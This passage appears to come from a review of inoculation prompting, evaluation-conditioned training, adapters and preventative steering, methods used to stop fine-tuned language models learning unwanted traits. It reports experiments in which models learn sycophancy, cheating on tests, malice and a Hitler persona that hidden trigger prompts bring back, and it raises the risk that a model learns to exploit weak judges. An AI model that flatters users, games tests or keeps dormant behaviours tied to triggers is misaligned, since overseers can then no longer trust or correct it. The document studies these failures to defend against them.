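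To test the model, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on replies with two traits and inoculated against one of them. When the replies were playful and brief, asking for brevity in the training prompts removed almost all the learned brevity and kept nearly all the playfulness. When the replies were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also blocked empathy, because playful replies tend to be empathetic. Across 32 combinations of traits and instructions, k was consistently close to 1.

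An overseer can therefore compare instructions before training by measuring how much of each trait they elicit. Across prompts, how strongly an instruction elicited the unwanted trait correlated with how well it worked in training, at 0.90 in the review setting, 0.69 for harassment, and 0.57 for both agreement and coding with the Mixtral model. The check only requires querying the model, but it fails if the model doesn't follow instructions. The Qwen 2 base model never cheated when told to, even though some of the same instructions worked in training.

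### Labels that describe the judge

Inoculation requires the overseer to know which behaviour to ask for, whereas Evaluation Conditioned Training requires only a description of how someone will judge each answer. *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training* proposes adding this description to every training prompt as a label, and varying both the judging and the label. This is meant to teach the model to meet whatever standard the label describes. At deployment, the overseer uses a label that describes a better judge than any available in training.

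In the first experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on about 1,900 news articles with a strong or moderate slant to the left or right. Every prompt asked for an unbiased article. For one model, the prompts also included a label with the slant of the article's judge. For a second model, the label had a random slant, and a third model's prompts had no label. In testing, the first two models got a new label that described an unbiased judge.

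| | Correct labels | Random labels | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that failed on objectivity | 0% | 23% | 27% |
| Reduction in bias score from using correct labels instead | – | 41.8% | 53.9% |

The model trained with random labels is an important control. It was given the same "unbiased" label in the test but showed more bias, so the learned connection between label and slant mattered. But the original Llama model, before any of this training, already passed 97.5% of the time with that label. The labels therefore protected an existing ability from the slanted articles rather than creating a new one. An unbiased judge also lies between the left and right judges used in training, so the test does not show that a model can extrapolate to a better judge.

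In the second experiment, Qwen-2.5-7B judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. When the user was wrong, saying so earned 1 point and agreeing earned s points, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5. The label gave s as a "suggestibility level" from 33% to 100%. If these levels are evenly spread, a model without the label averages 1 point either way, so the reward doesn't favor correcting the user. A model with the label can learn to correct users whenever the level is below 67%.

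When the label was set to 0% for the test, the model agreed with wrong answers less often than models trained with random labels or none. Agreement was lowest with labels near zero but rose slightly close to 0%, perhaps because that label was further from the training range. Again, the training data already rewarded honesty at the lower label values, so the model did not have to be more honest than its best feedback encouraged. The result also depended on putting the label in bold, tuning the settings and rewarding varied answers early in training.

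A model could also treat the deployment label as untrue if no real judge has ever met that standard. The researchers expect the model to rely on the label at least partly, but are uncertain. A commenter raised the risk that a model trained this way could learn to exploit weak judges better when the label describes one, so overseers should test the model with labels for both weak and strong judges.

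### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

An inoculated model can behave well on ordinary prompts and badly on ones that resemble its training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in the format of the 90 examples. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of these called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time once the instruction was removed.

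With the instruction restored, however, nearly all the answers named Hitler. The prompts "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. Results varied widely between training runs. The first of these prompts produced the name 0% of the time in some models and 90% in others. A second inoculation instruction worked better, and only very similar prompts brought the persona back.

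The method of training affects how easily this happens. When GPT-4.1 was trained on false trivia answers it had written itself, the exact inoculation instruction produced misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. With the self-written answers, similar and opposite instructions produced no misaligned answers. Training on self-written answers did not help Qwen3-32B in a related test, though. Including the reasoning behind the answers also reduced the problem but did not remove it.

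O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness in the models they had taught about a special mode for unsafe behaviour. Mentioning a quarantine raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions close to the training data and from 0.17 to 0.37 on other questions. Negating the original instruction often still triggered the behaviour.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts tend to bring a behaviour back when they put the model in an internal state like the one it had during inoculated training. Similarity of internal states predicted this effect better than similarity of wording or meaning, though only in Qwen2.5 models and for two behaviours. An overseer with access to the model's internals could use this similarity to decide which prompts to test first.

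*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) replaces the English instruction with a new token that users can't enter after deployment. This worked against cheating on tests but failed against sycophancy and harassment. Africa and Holmes conclude that the method leaves the behaviour in the model but ties it to inputs that nobody can enter.

Ordinary prompts are therefore not enough to test an inoculated model. Riché and colleagues also use prompts that negate the training instruction, copy its sentence structure, repeat its key words in a harmless sense or mention the subject of the training task. They compare the model's answers with its answers to an unrelated prompt and with the original model's answers.

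### When the instruction becomes a spurious feature

If the same instruction accompanies every training example, it correlates completely with everything those examples teach. The model can then learn to show a wanted trait only when the instruction is present, which corresponds to a low k. The model is also likely to rely on the instruction because a fixed line of text is very easy for a network to detect.

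Tan and colleagues found that inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish had the unwanted effect of making it use fewer capitals. In later experiments, even adding an irrelevant line to the training prompts, such as a fact about Venus, sometimes suppressed what a model had learned once the line was removed. Part of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come from changing the prompt rather than from the instruction's meaning.

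Rewording the instruction from one example to the next makes it a less reliable feature, but it also weakens the protection from inoculation. When Grant and colleagues trained on sycophantic answers, the sycophancy score was 94.1 without inoculation, 5.6 on average with a single fixed instruction, and 41.1 with three instructions used at random.

The problem is worse when an instruction appears in only one kind of task. Suppose the shop adds "decide by the condition of the item" to refund requests but not to exchange requests. The model may learn to check the item's condition only when it sees that instruction, or treat the instruction as a sign that the customer wants a refund. Labels that describe the judge carry the same risk if one judge handles all the refunds and another handles all the exchanges. The overseer should spread each instruction or label across tasks and include examples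 of the wanted behaviour without it.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. The clean examples get varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait, and all the others get the inoculation instruction. In the main experiments, 5% of the examples were clean, but the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of the training.

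In all six settings, this reduced the unwanted trait, compared with ordinary inoculation, on prompts that did not ask for it. The models also kept more of the wanted trait on average. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation instruction helped less, so the change of prompts mattered too.

Mistakenly treating a bad example as clean considerably increased the unwanted trait, while inoculating a clean one did little harm. An overseer who is unsure about an example should therefore inoculate it. Replacing some of the bad answers under the instruction with clean ones also made the instruction a weaker trigger for the trait, roughly in proportion to the share replaced.

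### Adapters and changes to internal states

Riché and colleagues use *inoculation adapters* instead of written instructions. The adapters use LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

1. Train one adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait. The data can come from an unrelated source.
2. Attach this adapter, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the real data, which contain both traits.
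3. Discard the first adapter and deploy the model with the second.

The first adapter supplies the unwanted trait during training, so training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. Since the training prompts contain no special line, no such line can become a trigger. In three settings where inoculation prompting had created triggers, the researchers found none with the basic version of the method. An automated search for harmful prompts also found none, though that is weak evidence that none exist.

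Adapters can also induce traits that no prompt will elicit. In one setting, the training answers were all in French encoded with a cipher that the model couldn't use on request. The overseer wanted French without the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed, but adapters produced models that answered in ordinary French.

The basic version suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting did. Two variants add trainable gates that adjust how strongly the first adapter acts on each input. The more elaborate variant kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary training on the same data, but it suppressed the unwanted trait less than the basic version did. It also brought back some triggers, all weaker than those from inoculation prompting. The averages over nine settings favoured the adapters, but with wide margins of error.

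*Preventative steering* and *concept ablation fine-tuning* act directly on the model's internal state, a list of numbers a. Steering requires a direction v for the unwanted trait. Grant and colleagues compute v as the model's average state on answers with the trait minus its average state on answers without it. During training, steering adds ε·v to a, where ε sets the strength.

Concept ablation removes the unwanted concept instead. For a single direction u of length 1, it computes

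new state = a − (a·u)·u

If the activation a is (3, 4) and the concept corresponds to the first number, steering with v = (1, 0) and ε = 2 gives (5, 4), while ablation gives (0, 4). Both changes apply only during training. Steering supplies the trait so that the model needn't learn it, whereas ablation prevents the model from using the concept to fit the data.

Grant and colleagues compared steering with inoculation prompting on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training answers were malicious, and in one version they were also written in capitals, which represented a harmless trait to keep. The researchers chose settings for the two methods that preserved about the same amount of capitalization. The last column comes from a separate test, in which training continued on a model that was already malicious, and compares that model's score with an unprotected model's.

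| Method | Malice score, out of 100 | Text in capitals | Effect on existing malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 91.9 | 99.4% | – |
| Inoculation, three prompts | 31.5 | 54.8% | −0.7 |
| Preventative steering | 37.5 | 50.8% | −61.0 |

Inoculation and steering prevented new malice about equally well, but only steering removed much of the existing malice. In a similar test on a less malicious model, a single fixed inoculation prompt did somewhat better than three, but still far worse than steering. Measurements during training suggest one reason is that inoculation brought the push towards malice close to zero, while steering reversed it. Steering still gave some protection when the researchers cancelled this part of the training signal, so the reversal explains only part of the effect.

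In Riché and colleagues' nine settings, concept ablation did worse on average than prompting, steering or adapters. So did a method that keeps the model's answers to neutral prompts close to the original ones. In the three settings where prompts could not elicit the trait, steering succeeded in two and ablation did slightly better than prompting.

These internal methods require the overseer to have access to the model's weights and to collect data that isolate the unwanted trait or concept. Inoculation prompting needs only a sentence and works through an ordinary fine-tuning service, so it is easier to try first when a prompt can elicit the trait.
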